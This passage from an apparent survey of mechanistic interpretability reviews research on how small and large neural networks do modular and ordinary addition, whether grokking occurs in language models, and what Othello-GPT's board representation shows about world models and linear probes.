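Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the networks learn a small set of vectors, which are rearranged by the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues identified. Both earlier teams had missed this. For reorderings of five objects, one such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues then converted their own explanation and the earlier ones into formal guarantees of accuracy. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, while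 the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

The dispute is a reason for caution about the methods. Everyone involved could check every possible input, and the mathematics of the task was well known. Weights, activations and ablations supported the first explanation, but a different team found the strongest evidence against it.

### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* tries to return to a single explanation, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. To see how the exact theorem works, suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone allows several numbers, but only 10 satisfies both.

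A prime such as 7 or 113 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. In the approximate version, each frequency picks out a group of plausible answers instead. In the example with *p* = 7, the answers with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3 for *k* = 1; 2, 5 and 6 for *k* = 2; and 0, 2 and 4 for *k* = 3. Only 2 is in every group. The coset neurons of Stander and colleagues are similar, except that their groups are exact.

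The evidence for modular addition is broad. The researchers trained networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and replaced the neurons' activity with simple wave formulas. The networks usually stayed accurate, although later layers of the transformers needed more complicated formulas. When *p* was 66, which is not prime, the networks preferred frequencies that gave exact groups. The general claim about groups is still a conjecture, because the researchers didn't test groups between modular addition and full sets of reorderings.

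This account is broad because it leaves out detail. It covers the pizza algorithm, for example, but someone who knew only this account couldn't predict that a pizza circle fails when *a* and *b* are opposite. Whether the finding carries over from one small network to another therefore depends on what a researcher wants to predict.

### Multiplication in the wrong order

In 2024, two teams reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, with none standing out, which suggested a more complicated algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the apparent complexity came from the analysis, which listed the numbers in their usual order.

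Multiplication modulo a prime *p* becomes addition modulo *p* − 1 when each number is replaced by its position in a list of powers of a suitable base. When *p* is 7, the base can be 3, whose first six powers leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 when divided by 7. To multiply 5 by 4, we add their positions in this list, 5 and 4, to get 9. The list repeats after six entries, so position 9 has the same entry as position 3, which is 6. This is correct, since 20 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 6.

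Nguyen trained a transformer with the same design and settings as Nanda and colleagues used, changing only the task. None of the 512 neurons was tuned mainly to a single frequency with the numbers in their usual order, but 496 were after reordering. Reordering also made four frequencies stand out in the table of number vectors and raised the table's concentration score from 0.07 to 0.58, where 0 is an even spread and 1 is complete concentration. The evidence is less complete than for addition because Nguyen reports no ablations and the pattern appeared in only about 80% of repeated training runs.

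Nguyen could find the right order because the mathematics of multiplication was already known. Researchers studying a language model usually don't know what structure to look for. If its activity looks disorderly, they can't easily tell whether the model is complicated or they have chosen the wrong way to describe it.

### Does grokking happen in language models?

Language models may also add with circles, but grokking is a claim about training, and language models are usually trained very differently from Nanda and colleagues' network. That network saw the same few thousand questions thousands of times, while a language model typically reads a huge and varied collection of text about once.

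Even in small networks, the delay depends on the set-up. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) removed the delay from modular addition and multiplication by forcing every vector in the residual stream to have the same length. Training and test accuracy then rose together from the start. Making attention uniform also removed the delay. But when Yildirim applied the fixed-length rule to reorderings of five objects, the networks memorised the training examples and never generalised during the experiment. The same delay may therefore not appear in a language model, which has to learn many kinds of task at once.

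In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using ten versions saved during training. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each version to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge.

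They did not find grokking across the model as a whole. OLMoE memorised different texts at different times, and its test scores improved at different times too. The researchers found what they call "local" grokking when they paired groups of training texts with similar test questions. Within these pairs, test accuracy rose some time after the loss on the training texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts the model had memorised later.

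The comparison with the toy model is loose. The researchers themselves point out that a low loss on a text the model has read once, or not yet read, doesn't necessarily mean the model has memorized it. They also grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, which makes a sharp rise within each group more likely. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone caused the pattern, and that the definition of grokking did not include a separate validation set.

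OLMoE routes each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, or "experts". After the loss on a set of texts levelled off, its routing of different texts became more alike. This similarity tracked test accuracy closely, with correlations above 0.9 in absolute value, whereas training loss tracked it much less reliably. The change resembles the hidden progress that Nanda and colleagues observed. However, the correlations rest on at most ten versions of one model, and nobody has shown that the change in routing causes the improvement.

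Muckatira and colleagues designed a closer equivalent of the original test. They trained language models with 35 to 130 million parameters and checked whether each model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" to "Raymond is selling this sketches". They separated cases where the key phrase ("this sketch" or "this sketches") had appeared word for word in the training text from cases where it had not.

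In their main model, accuracy reached 80% on familiar phrases 100 to 900 training steps earlier than on unfamiliar ones. Random divisions of the same sizes usually didn't produce such a lag. But the result covers only five of the 67 sets of sentences in the benchmark. The researchers had excluded sets that the models learned too early or never learned well, among others, and one of the six that remained showed no lag. Familiar phrases probably also contain more common words, which a random division doesn't control for. A model that hasn't seen a phrase may still have seen the same grammatical rule many times.

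Language models can therefore do better on familiar material first and catch up on unfamiliar material later. Grokking was so striking in the toy model because test accuracy stayed poor long after training accuracy was perfect, then jumped suddenly across the whole task. Neither study found this pattern.

The stronger expectation persists. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents grokking as a reason to think that much longer training could help language models generalise when developers run out of new text. Such training would require many passes over the same data. OLMoE was trained for roughly one pass, and Muckatira and colleagues stopped after 2,000 steps, so neither experiment tested the idea.

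## Ordinary addition in large language models

Language models see a lot of ordinary addition in their training text, in invoices, tables and homework, but little addition modulo 113. Since the work on modular addition, several teams have studied how pretrained models add, and they found periodic representations of numbers much like those in the toy model. The language models seem to combine these representations in a less tidy way, and the teams' accounts of the method differ. The modular addition results had given researchers reason to expect a single clean algorithm, perhaps even the clock.

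### Toys that add digit by digit

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token. The network was trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so it couldn't have memorised all the answers.

People usually add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it, but a transformer writes its answer from left to right and has to calculate the carries first. This network calculated each answer digit separately, one step before writing it. For the thousands digit, one head added the two thousands digits and ignored carries. A second checked whether the hundreds column came to ten or more, exactly nine, or less, and a third checked whether the tens column came to ten or more. These results have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations,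 and Quirke and Barez proposed that the MLP had memorised the right digit for each one, though they didn't test that step. On questions without carries, switching off the adding head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while switching off either of the other two raised it only to 0.08.

The explanation also predicted that the network would miss carries that start more than two columns to the right, because it uses no digits further away than that. In 445 + 555, for example, the units add up to ten, and the carry has to pass through two columns that each add up to nine before it reaches the thousands. The network did have high loss on such questions, which are rare enough that they would barely have affected its average accuracy.

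Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, then trained 46 small networks, mostly with two or three layers, on many more examples with long carries. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. The researchers derived an exact algorithm from them. It labels each column "carry", "no carry" or, if the digits add up to nine, "uncertain". An uncertain column takes its label from the column to its right, and this repeats until no column is uncertain. Every accurate network that could add contained all the required steps, although the heads that carried them out varied between networks. When the researchers kept only the 48 of 152 parts that they had assigned to the algorithm in one five-digit network, it retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 random parts.

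There is some evidence that larger models use a similar method. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found separate stages for adding digits and carrying in small networks, and reported "suggestive evidence" of the same in three language models with 7 billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their algorithm transfers. One obvious obstacle to this is that many language models read a number such as 226 as a single token, so they do not receive its digits separately.

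### Waves in a fine-tuned model

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for the kind of waves that Nanda and colleagues had found in modular addition. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to add two numbers of up to 260 each, and it answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. They then converted the output of each attention and MLP block directly into scores for the possible answers, from 0 to 520.

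For 15 + 93, some blocks gave high scores to every number near 108. Others gave high scores to numbers at regular intervals, as the MLP in layer 33 did with even numbers. A Fourier transform of the scores showed strong short waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 10 that peaks at 108 also peaks at 98 and 118, so it identifies the last digit but not the size. Long waves identify the approximate size but not the last digit. Ordinary addition needs this separate estimate of size, while modular addition doesn't because its answers wrap around.

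To test whether the model used these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed the long or the short ones from the blocks' outputs and measured accuracy again:

| Blocks changed | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The model's errors also fit this explanation. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model was often wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it was wrong by less than 6. The MLPs therefore mainly supplied the rough size of the answer, and attention most of the finer detail.

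The waves came from pretraining on general text. When the researchers trained the same network only on addition, starting from random weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy but showed no strong short waves, and its answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% when trained from random weights, but 100% when they gave it pretrained number vectors and kept those fixed. A toy model trained only on ordinary addition would therefore have been a poor guide to how the pretrained model adds. Toy models of modular addition were a better guide to the representation, even though their task was less like the real one.

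Most of these experiments used a model that the researchers had trained to add. GPT-J and Phi-2 showed similar waves without this training when the prompt contained four examples. For closed models, Zhou and colleagues could examine only the errors. All errors by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of ten, as were 87% of those by PaLM-2. This is weak evidence for waves, because a model that added column by column and missed a carry would also be off by a multiple of ten.

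### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) made the stronger claim that language models use the clock algorithm. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly, respectively.

They proposed that each model represents a number *a* by nine quantities:

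*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With only one period, this gives a helix, like a spring. For *T* = 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 lie directly above one another, one turn apart. The full version has four circles that share the same straight direction.

The researchers tested the helix with activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. They ran GPT-J on a sum, then changed the first number and ran it again. During the second run, they replaced the vector for the first number with the helix's approximation of the original vector. If the helix contains the information needed for the sum, this should make the original answer more likely. That answer's score rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied the original vector. Nine directions chosen to capture as much of the variation in the vectors as possible raised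 it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. The helix did worse than those nine directions on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models may also represent numbers in other ways.

A model could add two such numbers by adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. These add up to 1.5 turns, which ends at 0.5, the position for numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95.

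In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 moved the two helices to the final token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produced a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turned it into an answer. The researchers also described the most important 1% of neurons with formulas based on the helix. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with these formulas preserved about 75% of the performance.

This is good evidence that GPT-J builds a helix for *a* + *b*, but not that it does so by rotation. In the small networks, the clock and pizza algorithms both produced waves in *a* + *b*, but in different ways. A set of memorised rules might produce them too. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the trigonometric step and acknowledged that the clock might be one of several methods working together. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of their three models.

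### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B and concluded that these models have no single algorithm for arithmetic. In their account, many neurons each apply a simple rule, or heuristic, and together these make the right answer the most likely output.

The researchers first used patching to find the heads and MLPs involved in the four basic operations. When they replaced the activity of all other heads and MLPs in Llama3-8B with averages, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. One of these neurons was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range, so it helped with 226 − 68 = 158. Other neurons responded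 to properties such as whether the first number was even.

A program matched neurons to types of rule by comparing the questions that most activated a neuron with the questions the rule covered, counting an overlap of more than 60% as a match. It classified 91% of the important neurons. This figure depends on the 60% threshold and on the list of rules, which people had drawn up after looking at the neurons.

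The ablations are stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on the questions that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other questions. The model could still answer many of the affected questions, which is expected if several rules contribute to each answer. When the researchers instead chose neurons from all the rules that applied to a question, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

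Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. Its rules accumulated gradually, and the researchers saw no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. This differs from grokking in modular addition, where a general circuit replaces memorised answers. The researchers could have missed an earlier change, because they began at step 23,000 of 143,000, the first version they found to be good at arithmetic.

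### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two paths that operate in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer:

1. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two numbers of about those sizes.
2. That feature activates another for "the sum is near 92".

The other path works out the last digit exactly:

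1. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for adding numbers with those endings.
2. That feature activates another for "the sum ends in 5".

The two results together give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The model doesn't need a separate step for carrying the 1, because the rough estimate already reflects the full size of both numbers.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no such procedure in their trace. Their explanation is that a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic differently. The model's description therefore gave no useful evidence about the mechanism.

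The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also works outside written sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and so ended at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. So this part of the method is quite general, even though it consists of memorised sums.

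The trace is indirect because the method, introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, follows activity through a replacement model, in which more interpretable components approximate the original MLPs. The intervention on the journal citation matters because it tested part of the explanation in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

### How far the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about description. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activations of important neurons in GPT-J rise and fall periodically with *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. A neuron with a period of 2 is active for every second number, so Nikankin and colleagues could describe it as a rule for even numbers. A combination of longer waves could likewise produce a neuron that is active for results between 150 and 180. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some features similarly represent last digits and others represent approximate sizes. All four accounts of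 pretrained models are therefore compatible with the models combining periodic information about numbers with information about their size.

The two accounts differ more on how the model combines the two numbers. The clock applies one operation to every pair, while a bag of heuristics applies different rules to different pairs. GPT-J gets almost a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, which fits patchy rules better than a precise algorithm, but the clock could also fail that often if its inputs were noisy. Memorisation can also be part of an algorithm. The school method depends on a memorised table of one-digit sums, and a complete table of last digits gives the last digit of the sum for numbers of any length.

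The teams' figures can't settle the matter because they measure different things. In GPT-J, the helix reproduced about 86% of the effect of the first number's vector, which measures how much of the input the helix captures. The 96% in Nikankin and colleagues' study shows that they found the right parts of the model, but only their later ablations test what those parts do. Lindsey and colleagues give no overall figure for addition. Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features a partial explanation, which seems right for arithmetic as a whole, since the helix worked less well on several other tasks.

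Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that simple heuristics and more general mechanisms coexist in the same model, and that researchers should ask which handles a given task. Both may handle addition. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

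It is also hard to tell from a model's internals whether its method is general. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) set up a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will also solve altered versions of it. They tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. A probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

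### Carries in a newer model

The studies of pretrained models so far mostly used numbers short enough to be one token each. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers, which is closer to the task given to the digit-by-digit toy models. The model wrote the answer one digit at a time from the left, so it too needed each carry in advance.

They compared the model's activity with a quantity they call the carry potential, which is the total of the columns to the right, measured in units of the current column. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens come to 14 and the units to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds digit is

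14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

and the actual carry is the whole-number part, 1.

In the model's last layer, activity formed a cluster for each output digit, with smaller groups inside it for carries of 0, 1 and 2. Activity changed smoothly between these groups as the carry potential rose, so activity for a potential of 0.9 lay closer to the next carry's group than activity for 0.1 did. Errors were concentrated in the gaps between groups and were typically off by one. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model makes a noisy estimate of a continuous quantity and then in effect rounds it down. Small errors can change the carry only when the quantity is near a whole number.

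Quirke and colleagues' networks track the same information with three discrete labels. The difference shows up in long carries, such as the one in 445 + 555. By Wen and colleagues' formula, the potential for the thousands digit is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01, which is exactly the threshold of 1, so a model that estimates the carry could lose it through the slightest underestimate. The one-layer toy gets this sum wrong because it doesn't use digits far enough to the right. The same mistake in both models therefore wouldn't show that they have the same mechanism.

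Wen and colleagues' evidence is mainly correlational and comes from the last layer, where the model has nearly finished its calculation. Probes could often recover the correct digit even when the model wrote a wrong one, and the researchers used such signals to correct some errors.

### What carried over from the toys

The representation of numbers as waves carried over best from toy models to language models. Work on modular addition led researchers to look for these waves, and they found them in several pretrained models and showed by intervention that some of those models use them. A toy network's frequencies vary from one training run to the next, but the pretrained models tend to use periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit numbers written in base ten.

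The mechanism found in toy models carried over only in part. GPT-J builds a periodic representation of the sum, as the clock algorithm requires, but nobody has isolated the rotation that should produce it. Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough estimate with a table of last digits. The evidence that larger models use the small networks' exact carrying algorithm is only suggestive. Pythia-6.9B develops its rules gradually, which gives little reason to expect grokking in ordinary addition.

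Fourier analysis is also useful for studying addition in large language models, but it explains less than it did in the toy model. Researchers can find the same periodic components in a language model and still not know what else contributes to its answer.

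## Othello-GPT and the question of world models

A language model could predict text well by relying on a long list of correlations in its training data, or by using a world model, an internal representation of whatever produces the text. Researchers can rarely tell which it is for ordinary language, because nobody can write down the complete state of the world behind a sentence. Li and colleagues therefore used Othello, where the world is a board of 64 squares whose state is known after every move.

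Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. This result encouraged researchers to expect that language models also contain world models and store features as simple directions in their internal activity. Both expectations have some support, but a network can represent a board and still treat identical positions differently, and the directions in language models have proved less simple than those in Othello-GPT.

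### A network that sees only moves

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on the board. A move must enclose a straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the enclosed discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show its current colour.

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and nothing in the input indicated that there was a board or which squares were neighbours. After training, the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second network, trained on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never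 seen. However, the top choice is a lenient test. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability assigned to illegal moves rises during a game, to 7.1% at move 58.

Li and colleagues then used probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the activity, was wrong 20.4% of the time at the best layer, not much better than 26.7% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, itself a small network with a hidden layer, was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network.

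A nonlinear probe can do some calculation of its own, so the probe may have computed the board state instead of the network, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out. The comparison with the untrained network makes this less likely, because the same probe did barely better than a linear one there.

The interventions are stronger evidence. To change a square from white to black, Li and colleagues adjusted the activity at the latest move in small steps until the probe's output matched the new board. They repeated this at every later layer, because the next layer could otherwise restore the original disc. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that several layers build the board and several use it, so controlling the board may require changing many layers even though it may be readable from one.

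For example, if the edited board had eight legal moves, the researchers compared them with the network's top eight predictions and counted the legal moves that were missing and the illegal ones that were included. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, they reduced it from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards are an especially good test, because the network can't have learned which moves usually follow them.

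### Black or white, mine or yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and changed the labels. Instead of black and white, their probe distinguished "mine" from "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. A linear probe now read the board almost perfectly:

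| Method | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state of the square at that point in a game | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Three moves show the difference between the two sets of labels. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, where letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. Black plays C5 and captures D5. White plays C4 and captures D4, and black plays D3 and takes D4 back.

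| After the move | Player to move | Colour of E5 | E5 for that player | Colour of D4 | D4 for that player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black C5 | White | Black | Yours | Black | Yours |
| White C4 | Black | Black | Mine | White | Yours |
| Black D3 | White | Black | Yours | Black | Yours |

E5 stays black throughout, so its label relative to the player to move changes every turn. D4 changes colour twice and always belongs to that player's opponent.

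Suppose the network stores the relative label as a number *s*, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Let *t* be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. A linear probe can read *s* directly. A disc is black when *s* and *t* are equal, so a linear probe for colour would need a weighted sum

*ps* + *qt* + *r*

that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases of a black disc require *p* + *q* + *r* > 0 and −*p* − *q* + *r* > 0. Adding these gives *r* > 0. The two cases of a white disc require *p* − *q* + *r* < 0 and −*p* + *q* + *r* < 0, which gives *r* < 0. No weights satisfy all four conditions, even if the activity contains both *s* and *t*. A nonlinear probe can combine the two numbers in its hidden layer, which explains why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe succeeded.

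The relative labels also suit the task. A legal move encloses the opponent's discs, whatever their colour, so one set of rules works for both players. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, which fits this explanation.

They could also edit the board much more simply, by adding a single vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer. When they changed a disc's owner, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with Li and colleagues' step-by-step method. When they erased a disc, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

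Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later re-tested the two probes against a simple baseline that predicts the board from who placed a disc on each square and when, without working out captures. The baseline was right about 80% of the time. The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, so its accuracy was no evidence that the network tracks captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99%, well above the baseline.

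Nanda and colleagues presented their result as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in their activity. The case was persuasive because Othello-GPT had previously looked like a counterexample. Beckmann and Queloz use Othello-GPT as evidence in a broader argument about machine understanding.

But the same history makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since researchers can always blame a linear probe's failure on a wrong choice of labels. Nanda and colleagues recognised part of this problem when they warned against "projecting our preconceptions" and pointed out that linearity depends on how one defines the feature. For example, a neuron that stores the square of a distance represents the squared distance linearly but the distance nonlinearly.

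### How the network works out the board

Linear features helped researchers trace parts of the model's calculation. A square stops being empty once someone plays there, and attention heads in the first layer pass this information to later positions in the move sequence. A probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before these heads and 98.9% after them.

Captures are harder. A person would replay the game and update the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need about one layer per move, or up to 60 layers, to do this, and Othello-GPT has eight.

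Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) proposed in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the network instead combines many local rules. They traced one such rule through the first two layers. If the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards ownership by the player who just moved. The rule doesn't depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the errors. They also saw the represented owner of a square change back and forth between layers, as one would expect if many imperfect rules contribute.

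The next step, working out the legal moves from the board, looks more orderly. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a particular move legal, such as two opposing discs in a row with one of the player's own behind them. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that detected groups of these patterns almost without error. When they switched off such neurons in the middle and later layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by only 1.5% on average, but the probabilities of other moves hardly changed. Switching off similar neurons in the last layer instead raised the move's probability by an average of 15%.

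In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for rules more systematically by training a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activity from the board, the last move and the captured discs. Each tree made its prediction after at most four successive tests. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves well, but removing the neurons made its predictions much worse.

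They also tested whether neurons responded to the specific pattern in their rule. For each square, they switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move there legal, then compared positions with that pattern to positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. Outside the central 16 squares, the move lost more than 99% of its probability in 7.7% of the positions with the chosen pattern and in 0.76% of the others. The effect is specific but far from complete, so other parts of the network must also support these moves. Singh and colleagues mention one candidate, the capture circuits that Maar described in 2025, which don't follow such rules.

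Nikankin and colleagues also called arithmetic in language models a "bag of heuristics," and the term raises the same difficulty here. Together, the pattern neurons amount to Othello's actual rule for legal moves, written out case by case, rather than a set of rough guesses. One reader of Lin and colleagues' report pointed out that a program that checks every square in a loop also performs a long series of local checks, and that if it did them all at once, nobody could see the loop. The rules for captures are better described as heuristics because each can be wrong.

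Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out that a single compact algorithm exists alongside the rules. They also worried that a network with 25 million parameters is much too large for Othello and so has room to memorise many special cases, which could make it a poor stand-in for a language model.

### Larger networks and stricter tests

The board representation appears in networks of different sizes. Singh and colleagues report that Hazineh and colleagues (2023) found a linear board representation even in networks with one layer and one attention head, and that it grew stronger with depth. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the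 time. Prior training on language often made them slower to learn the game.

Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activity into another's, rather than probing individual squares. After this mapping, the similarity between pairs of models trained on random games ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, but it seems weaker, because two models can have similar representations without representing the board accurately. The models in this comparison had seen only 20,000 games and still chose illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time.

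Vafa and colleagues (2024) devised a stricter test, which Cao and colleagues summarise. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network with a coherent world model should allow the same continuations after each of them. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on championship games failed this test. It accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same position. When they replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. A network trained on random games didn't fail in this way.

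Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can predict legal moves and encode a readable board almost perfectly while probably relying on memorised statistics. "Almost perfectly" may be an overstatement, because another network, which Li and colleagues trained on championship games, chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and their best nonlinear probe misread 9.4% of its board squares.

Li and colleagues trained one network on about 140,000 championship games and the other on 20 million random ones, so the two differed in the amount of training data as well as its type. Random play covers the game far more evenly than expert play. Ordinary text is more like the championship games, because people write it for a purpose and leave out most possible sequences. The network that produced the famous result was trained on random games, so it is probably the less realistic guide to language models.

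A represented board can affect a network's predictions even if it fails the test for coherence. Li and colleagues found that editing squares in their championship network changed its predictions too, often for the squares that made a move legal. Nanda and colleagues found similarly mixed results in the network trained on random games. From about the middle of a game, it often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, and sometimes the full board never became readable. A simpler method may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. But editing the represented board in these late positions reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

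So a partial model can influence what a network does even if the network also uses shortcuts. But the failures that Vafa and colleagues found matter more for predicting behaviour in unfamiliar situations, because an internal board that affects most moves is little help if the network stops using it when play becomes unusual.

Cao and colleagues looked for signs of the game's rules, as well as its positions, in the network trained on random games. They inserted illegal moves and measured how far the network's activity moved from one turn to the next. A score based on this distance ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. This rose to about 75% when they first processed the activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. These results are correlational, and the scores for legal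 and illegal moves overlap considerably.

### Directions in language models

If language models also represent features as directions, researchers should be able to read those features with linear probes. Garg re-examined several well-known probes of Llama-2 models by comparing each with a simple predictor that uses only the wording of the input.

Some results held up well. Marks and Tegmark (2023) had trained a probe to separate true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger. On statements about Spanish–English translations, the probe was right 97% of the time, compared with 49% for the wording predictor. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) had reported that linear probes could recover the coordinates of places around the world. Their probes explained 88% to 91% of the variation in location, compared with 61% for fragments of the places' names.

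Other results were much less convincing. For places within New York City, predictions from the names alone were about as accurate as the larger model's probe and more accurate than the smaller model's. Chen and colleagues (2024) had used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social status from Llama-2's activity, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. A classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 92% to 98%. Llama-2 may still represent these attributes, but the probes' accuracy doesn't show that it does.

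The stronger form of the linear hypothesis also says how features combine. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes two principles from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. A model represents several features together by adding their vectors, and represents a more intense or more certain feature by a longer vector. In symbols, the activity is roughly

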